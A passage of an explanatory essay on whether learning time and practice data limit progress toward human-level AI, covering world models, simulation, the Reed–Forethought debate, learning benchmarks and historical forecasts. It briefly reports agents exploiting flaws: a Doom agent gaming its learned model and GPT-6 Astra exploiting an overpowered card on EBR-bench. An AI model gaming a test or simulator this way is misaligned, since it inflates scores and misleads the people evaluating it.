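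An agent trained this way may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. It discovered a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing. The agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The researchers then made the model's predictions less certain, so the agent could no longer rely on the trick. At the best setting, an agent survived an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

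Dreamer 4, built by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2025, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its own model of the game. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier program had done it without practising in the real game. In the same year, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot video. It chose movements by comparing their predicted results, and it picked up and moved objects in laboratories it had never seen, succeeding about 65 to 80 per cent of the time.

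The 2026 robot models GR00T 2, Dream-1 and the one in Runway's *Praxis-1* are "world action models", which combine prediction with control. GR00T 2 predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together. Videos without motor commands can then teach the model how objects behave, and a small amount of robot data connects that knowledge to the motors. This partly answers Goldberg's objection to video, since a model can learn that a tilted cup spills without knowing the exact position of anyone's fingers. By contrast, Generalist's *beyond world models* (2026) argues that a company with enough data on physical interaction does better to build a model for that purpose from the beginning. Generalist trained about 99 per cent of GEN-1's parameters from scratch.

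Practice inside a model learned from recordings can produce skills that nobody in the recordings had, much as AlphaZero discovered new strategies from the rules of chess. Such practice can't supply facts that the recordings leave out. A model trained on kitchen videos may predict how a cup falls, but it has no basis for predicting how well a new glue will hold the handle.

### What the environment costs

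Cotra's formula multiplies the model's compute by the amount of experience, but leaves out the compute needed to run the environment that supplies that experience. Critics later objected that this might omit most of the compute required. Cotra had already considered this in her report, arguing that for text, code, images and video, the environment is just stored data and takes almost no compute. For games, she thought that the agent and the game engine used similar amounts of compute, and that larger agents could still improve in the same games. If a simulated world needs other intelligent creatures, they can be copies of the agent.

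OpenAI Five supports her claim about games. Berner and colleagues estimate that running the games took about 30 per cent of the spending, and that running and updating the network took 60 per cent. Leaving out the games would understate total spending by less than a third, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about horizon length. But the team kept the cost of the games down by giving the network lists of numbers instead of pictures, and drawing every frame would have multiplied the compute many times.

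The larger the model, the smaller the share of total compute its environment takes. Cotra's transformative model does 10¹⁶ FLOP for each subjective second. Giving each copy an environment that used all the arithmetic of an Nvidia H100, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would raise the total by only 10 per cent.

The evolution anchor is more vulnerable to the objection. Cotra assumes 10²¹ worms, whose brains each do 10,000 FLOP a second. If their surroundings got as much computation as their brains, each worm would have 10,000 FLOP a second for all the soil, water and other creatures it touches. Giving each one 10¹¹ instead, the power of a very modest graphics card, would raise the total from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Simulating the Earth's surface in ten-metre squares instead, with 10¹² FLOP a second for each, would take only about half as much computation as the brains. Nobody knows how much detail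 evolution needed. Cotra also thought that developers could do better than nature by using smaller populations and testing directly for the abilities they wanted. Because she gave this anchor little weight, even 10⁴⁸ FLOP would hardly change her forecast.

### A world bigger than any simulator

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reject the whole approach. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because of the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, what an agent learns is only an approximation, which the agent must keep correcting from its own experience. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this.

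Javed and Sutton set out the big world hypothesis in a 2024 paper. An agent far smaller than its world can't store the best action for every situation, so it does better to learn about the part of the world it is in and adjust when it moves on. Bigger computers don't remove the problem, because the world also contains those computers and everyone who uses them.

The hypothesis is hard to deny, because a simulator is a small part of the world and can't contain a full copy of everything else. Even Dota 2 changed while OpenAI was developing its program to play the game. The game's owner released new versions with different items and maps, and the team had to adapt the program to one of them eight days before it played the world champions.

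That example also shows why the conclusion about simulation doesn't follow. Berner and colleagues adapted the existing program to each change with far less practice than a new one would have needed. If an agent has learned most of what it uses in simulation, it may need only a little real-world experience at a time, even if it has to keep learning from the world forever. It may even learn to adapt in the simulator. OpenAI's Rubik's cube network had a short-term memory, and because every simulated hand behaved differently, it learned to work out the properties of the one it was using. When the researchers erased that memory during a test, the hand slowed down and then recovered as the network gathered the information again.

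Sutton and Javed's argument is strongest for knowledge that is local or keeps changing, such as what one firm's customers want this month. An agent would be able to learn this only as fast as events happen. How much this would delay human-level AI depends on how much of people's work requires such knowledge, and the hypothesis includes no estimate of that.

### Skills that simulate well and skills that don't

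Walking suits simulation well. Engineers can measure a robot's legs and motors in advance, a bad step shows up within a second, and the next step can correct it. Randomly varying the simulation compensates for its remaining errors. Picking up a wet wine glass is harder because the result depends on friction that nobody has measured, and a robot that fails may not be able to try again.

AI can learn social skills well in simulation when the aim is to beat an opponent. A program that can defeat every strategy its copies invent in the video game *Dota 2* will usually defeat people too. Cooperation is harder to learn this way because it depends on what the other person expects. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained programs to prepare meals with a partner in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Programs that had practised only with copies of themselves worked very well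 together but much worse with people, who didn't share their habits. Programs that practised with a model of human players, based on recorded games, worked better with real people. Companies that build simulated offices for training AI face the same difficulty with their simulated customers and colleagues. An AI could rehearse a million negotiations overnight with these characters but learn mainly what the characters will accept.

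In science, simulation works where researchers know the equations and can solve them quickly. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program in simulation to control the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor, and it then held the real plasma in the required shapes without further training. Drug design is much harder to simulate. The laws that govern a protein's atoms are well understood, but one graphics chip takes roughly a day to simulate a millionth of a second of a single medium-sized protein's motion. At that rate, simulating one second would take about 2,700 years. Drug designers most need to know what a molecule will do to a sick person over several months, and that depends on biology that no one yet knows how to express in equations.

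## Whether missing practice data will hold AI back

Some of what a skilled worker knows comes only from dealing with real customers, patients or opponents, and a simulator can't supply it in advance. Building on this point in May 2026, Reed argued more broadly that most skills take practice and that AI companies have too little practice data. He therefore doubts that they can automate their own research and then quickly produce a system that surpasses people at everything. In September Forethought replied that missing data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

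Surpassing people at everything is a higher bar than human-level AI, but the argument applies to both, since a model that never practises negotiating is unlikely to match a good negotiator. Reed is concerned with how well AI performs, whereas Forethought's reply depends on how fast it learns, because Forethought expects AI researchers to invent a system that can learn from no more examples than a person needs.

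### The case for a shortage of practice

Reed argues in five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fill the gap.
5. So in most fields outside programming, the data will come only from putting AI to work throughout the economy.

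His evidence for the first step is that AI's abilities are uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet they are far from being able to practise law and can still lose at noughts and crosses. Their abilities seem to depend on what the training data covers, whereas he would expect them to rise together if models were gaining one general intelligence.

Reed's second step relies on the difference between describing a task and doing it. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that predicts code is already doing a programmer's work. Most other workers leave only commentary and advice, and learning their jobs from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At $50 an hour,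 even 10 billion hours would cost $500 billion for that one field. The next field should cost much less, because the model could already read, reason and program.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation won't help. First, automated researchers can't tell whether a model is improving at a skill they have no real examples of. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. Second, he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that a market reveals what people want only when they act. He compares this to *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours, in which the other players make his weeks of planning useless within about five minutes.

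The second step is the weakest, and Reed calls it partly a guess. He doesn't count how many jobs lack usable records, and companies can often pay someone to make those records.

### Practice made to order

Labs already pay for a great deal of practice data. Dwarkesh describes job advertisements seeking lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and consultants to write market research. The experts produce sample answers, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning.

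Other companies build reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. An environment for bookkeeping might contain an invented firm's invoices, its accounting software and a program that checks the finished accounts. According to Reed, the company Mechanize says that one engineer spends about a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. He takes this as a sign that models now gain abilities one at a time, whereas earlier increases in scale brought many at once.

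A lab can afford to spend a week of an engineer's time on each environment. Building 100,000 environments would take about 2,000 years of engineers' work, or $600 million at $300,000 a year. Money helps less when nobody can write the scoring program. An engineer can write a program to check whether accounts balance, but not one to judge whether a new business strategy was wise.

Training that needs so many examples can still be profitable because, as Dwarkesh notes, the developer spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If a lab spent a billion dollars on examples of one skill and then sold ten billion sessions that used it, the examples would add ten cents to the cost of each session.

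So even if the first two steps of the practice argument are largely right, AI could still match people at a large share of common office work without any improvement in how it learns. The argument is stronger for rare or changing tasks, which have too few customers to cover the cost. Reed expects labs to respond by taking over industries one at a time and running the businesses themselves, which would give them the records they lack.

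### Forethought's reply

Forethought separates three kinds of data shortage, and Reed's argument is almost entirely about the third. A lab short of *quantity* needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as extra programming tasks of the same difficulty. A lab short of *quality* needs better examples of the same skills. A lab short of *coverage* has no examples of a skill at all. For instance, it might have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

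Forethought also divides future progress into phases, and expects data to matter differently in each.

| Phase | Likely shortage | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling, until AI matches people at AI research | Quantity and quality of text; coverage of skills such as research judgement | A plausible delay |
| Software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI without needing more chips | Data better than any expert can produce; material on newly invented techniques | Slower progress that still accelerates |
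| Broad deployment | Examples from thousands of particular jobs | A few months of collection |

Forethought thinks AI companies would rarely lack practice data in the second phase, because their models would be learning the companies' own work. If a model designs experiments badly, its developers can study the failures and write new exercises. They also won't need ever more data, since they can reuse the same text for each experiment.

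Data quality is a harder problem. Labs have improved their data by filtering out poor pages and hiring better experts. Forethought cites reports that an OpenAI project called Mercury pays former investment bankers to build financial models for AI training. Once AI surpasses the experts, it would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when AI passes the level of the best human data. The effect may be small, because labs are already near that level in many areas and progress may not have slowed there.

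Newly invented techniques create another problem, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, not from the original paper alone. If AI invents a replacement, only a few AI-written papers will describe it. A model that still needs thousands of examples may then fall below human level at research it began itself. Developers could have AI write many examples, but this takes compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text. Developers could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but that would slow them down too.

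Forethought argues that progress can accelerate despite both problems, because each makes every step harder by roughly the same amount. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without a shortage.

| Effect of the shortage | First advance | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every advance takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
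| The delay factor starts at 1.5 and grows by half each time | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

The second row still accelerates but the third does not, so the conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. That assumption is reasonable for the paradigm tax, since a learner that becomes good enough at mastering new techniques won't face it again. The assumption is less certain for data quality, because work may get harder to check the further it goes beyond what experts understand.

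### How much room there is for a slowdown

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives some idea of how large a handicap would matter. In this model of AI research, people do some tasks and AI does the rest, with the number of researchers and chips fixed. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if two returns are both greater than 1:

efficiency return = λ × η ÷ β

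capability return = λ × μ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

- η is the percentage rise in AI's research output per unit of compute when AI technology improves by 1 per cent.
- μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, for the same improvement.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
- λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts.
- σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another.

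An efficiency return of 1 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. If the return is above 1, each doubling of research takes less time than the one before, even with the same chips.

Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate a capability return of 3.45 (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain. The explosion happens in 49 per cent of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

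If the return is 1.07, a 7 per cent slowdown in efficiency progress would be enough to bring it below the threshold of 1. Much of the measured progress in compute efficiency comes from better text, which labs selected from what people had already written. If those gains ran out and nothing replaced them, the return could easily drop below 1. But if AI could keep producing equivalent gains for a constant extra cost, the return would not change, and Forethought would be right that progress still accelerates.

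A more serious problem, which Forethought itself mentions, is that some algorithms help only in larger training runs, so progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. Halving Tadepalli's central estimate gives 0.54, which is too low for an explosion. Forethought agrees that this problem could very plausibly block an explosion, but classes it as a shortage of compute. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for training and experiments, so it can't show how likely such a block is.

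The first phase is not over either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### The premise on which they part

Neither side expects AI to master every job without doing any of them. Forethought's forecast includes a phase of broad deployment, and Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible. They disagree about whether, before that deployment, automated researchers working mainly inside a data centre can invent an AI that learns from as little experience as a person does.

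If researchers can invent a machine that learns as quickly as a person, Reed's third step is much weaker. A new employee also starts with no record of how that particular office works, and creates the necessary data by working there. The machine could do the same, and copies in different offices might share what they learned. If researchers can't invent one, AI companies will have to keep assembling enormous data collections for one job after another.

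Forethought is optimistic because it thinks a learning algorithm can work in domains where the networks it has trained can't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for sound and images. People can learn string theory with learning abilities that evolved among hunters.

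These examples vary in strength. AlphaZero's method relies on the fixed rules, clear winner and perfect simulator that chess and Go both have. The transformer carries over to more varied material, but it needs a great deal of data in each new field, so it doesn't show that *sample efficiency* carries over. The human case is the closest to what Forethought needs, but Reed also uses it, as evidence that a good learning algorithm has to develop on a varied set of problems. Both readings fit, because our ancestors faced varied problems, including weather, illness, predators and one another, but these didn't include everything people would later learn, such as string theory.

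A data centre holds more variety than Reed acknowledges, including mathematics, programs, games, recordings of the outside world and the researchers' own work, which gives real feedback. Forethought also expects the automated researchers to have some real tasks for testing their ideas, and an AI company could get such tasks from its customers. However, most of these problems give feedback quickly. An algorithm that learned quickly from tests lasting a few hours might do poorly when the consequences of a decision take a year to appear, and no one inside the data centre would discover this until the year had passed.

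EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* reports a study that gives a little direct evidence about whether such improvements transfer. Language models rewrote an agent's harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and actions. Their changes raised scores on the games used to develop them. On other games the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95 per cent range from a loss of 1.44 to a gain of 7.35, so the true effect could be zero. Changing a harness is a much smaller step than inventing a new learning algorithm. But the result shows how easily an automated researcher can improve a system on the problems it is working on without improving it on others, as Reed predicts.

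### Where AI is strong and where it is weak

If practice matters as much as Reed thinks, models should be best where they can attempt a problem endlessly and find out at once whether they succeeded. Mathematics fits this very well, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

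Nobody had solved those problems before, so the model can't have learned the solutions from examples. This is strong evidence against any version of the practice argument in which AI only repeats its training data. With enough practice in a field, models can go far beyond existing human work.

Scores in other fields are much lower. The first three in this table come from OpenAI, the fourth from Terminal-Bench and the last from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

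| Kind of work | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software | ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Very hard mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Using ordinary computer programs | OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Scientists' own workflows | Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| Preparing tax work from client records | DAYJOB: Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% |

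The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The science score is from the test's launch, and newer models have beaten it. In the tax test, an attempt passes only if it reaches 95 per cent on a marking scheme, so an accountant who scored 90 per cent would fail too. Surge AI also sells training data, so it gains when a test shows that models need more.

Even so, GPT-6 Astra scored only 4.8 per cent on the tax test, compared with 98 per cent in mathematics. Slow feedback can't explain the difference, because an expert can mark a tax return the same day. Tax rules are mostly in print, but the web lacks a record of accountants going through a client's muddled papers and noticing what the client forgot to mention. This fits Reed's distinction between describing a task and doing it, though a lab can close the gap by hiring accountants.

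Such gaps can close quickly. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, report that leading models could barely beat the card-based video game *Slay the Spire* a few months earlier, but by October they won over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Each game ends in a clear win or loss, though, and both sides expect fast progress on tasks of that kind.

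### Learning a board game over ten attempts

A model can score highly on a task because it learned the task quickly or because it had practised something similar in training. Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to test learning itself, by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the section used in the test.

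Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current procedure. A model gets the rules, a map and a way to look up cards, then plays the section ten times. Its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of its last two attempts. The model's parameters never change. Its context window can't hold all ten games, so software periodically condenses what has happened, and the model has to write notes to be sure of keeping any particular lesson.

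In the first results, from July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about as well at the end of 30 attempts at a board game as at the start (Ou and Burnham 2026, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*). Newer models beat older ones because they began at a higher level.

The models' mistakes were fairly basic. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets 15 rounds a day, while a player playing at random loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. A guide with an experienced player's advice raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed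 guide later helped more.

To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI then ran each model under two conditions:

learning score = best of the last two games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

At the time of an outside review in July, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. This improvement came about five months after the first results, which had looked like good evidence of a lasting weakness.

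The comparison with people has some limits. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through personal and professional contacts, and two dropped out. The human learning score is the difference between people's first two games and their last two, while AI models have a separate run in which they must do well immediately. People knew their first games wouldn't count, which could have inflated their improvement, although Epoch AI saw no one treating those games as throwaways. If their improvement was inflated, the models' near-parity is more impressive.

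A high score can also come from one discovery. In September GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting an overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure.

The outside reviewers, Generality Labs, found the game well made but thought the set-up held models back. Agents filled their notes with trivia and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI declined to make them tidy up, because keeping useful notes is part of what it wants to measure. Better scaffolding might therefore produce more learning than the published scores show. However, Ou and Burnham thought that training on similar games could raise the scores, so some of the later gain may come from labs teaching models to practise games.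 That would still be progress in learning, but over a narrower range than one would assume from the headline.

### Learning a small game with fewer moves than a person

ARC-AGI-3 measures more directly how much experience a model needs. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the group behind it, counts actions, so a model that solves a game only after a long search scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules.

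ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. This is a fairly demanding comparison because it leaves out people who failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

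Astra's score depends on what it can carry over from one step to the next. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7 per cent. When it also kept its hidden reasoning, and software condensed long games, its best score was 99.9 per cent. At the lowest reasoning effort above none, the scores were 17.5 and 98 per cent respectively. With the same parameters, the model therefore learns far better when it doesn't have to reconstruct its thinking from notes.

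Astra needed half as much experience as a person to learn short games with consistent rules, which weakens Dwarkesh's claim that models need hundreds of teachers for each new skill. The count excludes both Astra's pretraining and the person's childhood, so it is close to the comparison he asks for between models and educated adults. But OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, and ARC Prize points out that the games have predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the world. People tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. EBR-bench covers about 20 to 40 hours of play, and models have almost caught up with people on it. Neither test covers the months it takes to become good at a job.

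### Learning that lasts

In continual learning, a model keeps learning after it is deployed and retains what it learns. This matters to both sides because it would turn ordinary use into practice. An AI that retained each correction from a client would not need an expert to write examples beforehand.

Most systems tested in 2026 learn by keeping notes or changing their harness, and they often fail to use what they record. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes an experiment in which Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games, and gave the same games to four kinds of AI agent designed to improve themselves. Over about ten matches, students generally stopped taking the largest immediate gain and began to plan ahead, and 29 of them improved on the researchers' measures of play. The agents improved only briefly and unevenly. They reflected on their games,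 but Guo and colleagues found that they couldn't turn those reflections into lasting changes to their play. The experiment came before Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 made their gains on EBR-bench, so the weakness may already be smaller.

New abilities can also interfere with old ones. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests agents on 802 tasks while adding tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages. Although the model's parameters did not change, having more options to choose from caused leading agents to fail tasks they had previously solved. The largest drop was 34.7 per cent. A company that kept adding tools to an AI assistant might therefore find it getting worse at last year's work, which rarely happens with experienced employees.

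Longer tests are beginning to appear. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives agents feedback on tasks that can run for more than 12 hours, on the grounds that no fixed training set can cover tools and problems that don't exist yet. Twelve hours is short compared with an apprenticeship, although an agent may do several days of human work in that time.

If continual learning becomes reliable, access to workplaces may limit it more than the algorithm does. A hospital or law firm may let an AI learn from its cases but forbid the developer to share what it learns with other customers. The AI would then have to learn much of the job again at each organisation. Reed thinks organisations with records of such work have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI companies will have to persuade them to share.

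## How past forecasts handled learning time

The idea of an AI that learns on the job, like a new employee, is older than the field of AI. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a machine with a child's mind and then educating it. Forecasters have disagreed ever since about whether the teaching would be the slow part. Several of the dates they predicted have now passed, so one can compare what they expected to be scarce with what was actually scarce.

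### Educating a child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing expected computers to play the imitation game well in about fifty years. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that after five minutes the average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

He expected programming labour to be the obstacle. He guessed that the machine would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits, and he could write about 1,000 digits of program a day:

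60 programmers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Turing estimated that sixty people could just finish the programming by 2000 if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then teaching it. As a first approximation, he assumed that the teaching would take as much work as a human child's education.

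Turing did not account for learning time when he forecast a date of 2000. He expected researchers to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better one. If each machine took 20 years to teach, there would be time for only two in a row between 1950 and 2000, although researchers could presumably give up on a bad one early. Turing noted that parts of existing machines already worked a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but that speed would not have let a human teacher talk any faster.

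Turing also saw the problem of sparse feedback. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil gets. A child who had to learn the poem *Casabianca* by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. Turing concluded that the machine must also take instructions given in language.

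Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators judged Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to be the human in 56 per cent of five-minute tests when it was instructed to play a character. At one byte each, its parameters fill about 3 × 10¹² bits, which is 3,000 times the storage Turing estimated. It also trained on tens of thousands of times as many words as a child hears and reads, but the training took only months because nobody had to teach it in person.

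I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine far cleverer than any person before the end of the twentieth century. He expected the difficulty to be hardware. He thought the machine would probably need a vast artificial neural network with its parts working in parallel. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child.

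Good estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, a number that computers could already store. At ten words per statement, that is 100 million words, half of Dwarkesh's figure for the number a person hears and sees by adulthood. Good did not estimate how long it would take to teach a machine.

Good noticed a shortage of data. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs, and he thought it impractical to collect enough text to count how often each pair goes together. He proposed having the machine group similar words, so that knowing "bus" goes with "fare" would help it infer that "ferry" does too. Language models also learn such similarities, but they have the huge sample of text that he thought nobody could collect.

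In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff considered ideas scarcer than machines. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which would probably take 2 to 25 years but could take anywhere from 1 to 50. He allowed another 5 to 10 years for a machine that could read English and improve itself, and a few more for one that matched people in fields such as mathematics and science. If "a few" means three, his likely range for that last machine runs from about 1995 to 2023.

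Solomonoff thought a machine would have to learn English, because the meaning of a phrase varies too much with context for anyone to program every case. He suggested starting the machine on very simple sentences and moving to harder ones. He expected the first intelligent machine to cost a great deal to train and the next to cost very little, because the first machine's memory could be copied into it.

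He then used two equations to show what might happen once such machines joined in computer research:

growth of the research community: dc/dt = R × x

growth of computing power per dollar: d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

- c is the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human ones.
- x is the computing power a dollar buys, compared with the start.
- R is the fraction of the human community that a year's spending on machines could match at starting prices.

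The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1. If R is 0.1, c becomes infinite after 11 years, which Solomonoff took to mean growth of at least a hundredfold. In these equations, a new machine counts as a trained researcher as soon as someone pays for it. That is reasonable for whatever the first machine already knows, because its knowledge can be copied. But a research community a hundred times as large would keep inventing techniques that its members had to learn, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

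AI now contributes to original mathematics, one of the fields Solomonoff named, so the late end of his range was close for that field. AI also learned English from examples, as he recommended, but the examples were mostly in shuffled order, and no one developed the general theory he thought had to come first.

### Typing in common sense

In the 1980s Douglas Lenat became convinced that knowledge was the scarce input. His programs AM and Eurisko had made discoveries in mathematics and other fields and then stopped finding new ones. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) report in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that Eurisko ran for several thousand hours and that, to their surprise, computer time did not limit it. It had started with too little knowledge, and a learner that knows very little learns very slowly.

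They proposed to overcome this in three stages. People would first type in a broad body of common sense by hand. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and when it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would keep learning by making discoveries. Lenat had begun the first stage in 1984 with the Cyc project.

Lenat and Feigenbaum put the knowledge required at under a million "frames", each describing one concept. They gave three independent estimates, one of which was based on a childhood. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had suggested that people form about four long-term memories an hour, and Lenat and Feigenbaum counted 200,000 hours from birth to the age of 21:

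200,000 hours × 4 memories an hour = 800,000

They estimated that entering a million frames would take 200 person-years, spread over about a decade, and cost $50 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, each person would enter 2.5 frames an hour, which is slower than Minsky's child learns, but twenty people could share the work.

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected Cyc's knowledge base to grow from half a million entries to about 50 million by the end of 1994. Around then, he expected it to become cheaper for Cyc to learn mostly on its own and from texts. He joked that machines would learn on "September 1, 1994", exactly ten years after the project began. He also considered raising a robot like a child, including sending it to kindergarten, but that would first require working out all the instincts and drives evolution had built into people.

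Cyc did not reach the point where reading could take over from entering knowledge by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that 100 person-years of labour had produced about a million hand-entered rules, and that the project was still "moving toward the transition point". In *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, Will Knight described Cyc as ready for commercial use after 31 years of gathering knowledge. By the end, it held around 30 million assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years of labour, ten times the original estimate.

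Lenat was right that understanding language takes a lot of common sense. One of his examples was the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. But he was wrong that this knowledge could not come from published text. He argued that nobody publishes facts such as "you have to be awake to eat", because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. Language models worked out many such facts from text whose writers took them for granted. By 2019, a language model with some extra training on similar puzzles could resolve about 90 per cent of sentences like the one about the police.

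Reed, like Lenat, argues that the written record lacks something a machine needs, which in Reed's case is practice data. Cyc shows that a fact missing from the text can still be inferred from it. This is weaker evidence about skills, because a learner can't infer its own future mistakes from other people's writing.

Lenat and Feigenbaum made an early argument that some work has to be done in sequence. A million people working on a cure for cancer could not finish in a fraction of a second, they wrote, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine the next round. That is still true of cancer research. They used the argument against highly parallel machines, including neural networks, but learning from text turned out to be very easy to divide among many chips.

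### Dates based on hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast the brain computes and projected when computers would catch up. One of his methods was to work out how much computation a robot needs to detect edges in an image, as the retina does, and scale that up to the whole brain. This gave 10¹⁴ operations a second. Karnofsky's 2021 *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* gives Moravec's 1988 forecast for human-level machines as 2010 to 2020.

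IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, earlier than forecast, but no human-level AI followed. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, Blue Gene/L would have needed 12 years to do the computation of a 32-year childhood, even with the right algorithm. On Cotra's higher estimate of the brain's speed, it would have needed more than 120 years.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a character representing Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer at the time, objects that Moravec forgot about training. Yudkowsky doesn't endorse the objection, and his own character replies that it would seem obvious only to someone who had never known any method except deep learning.

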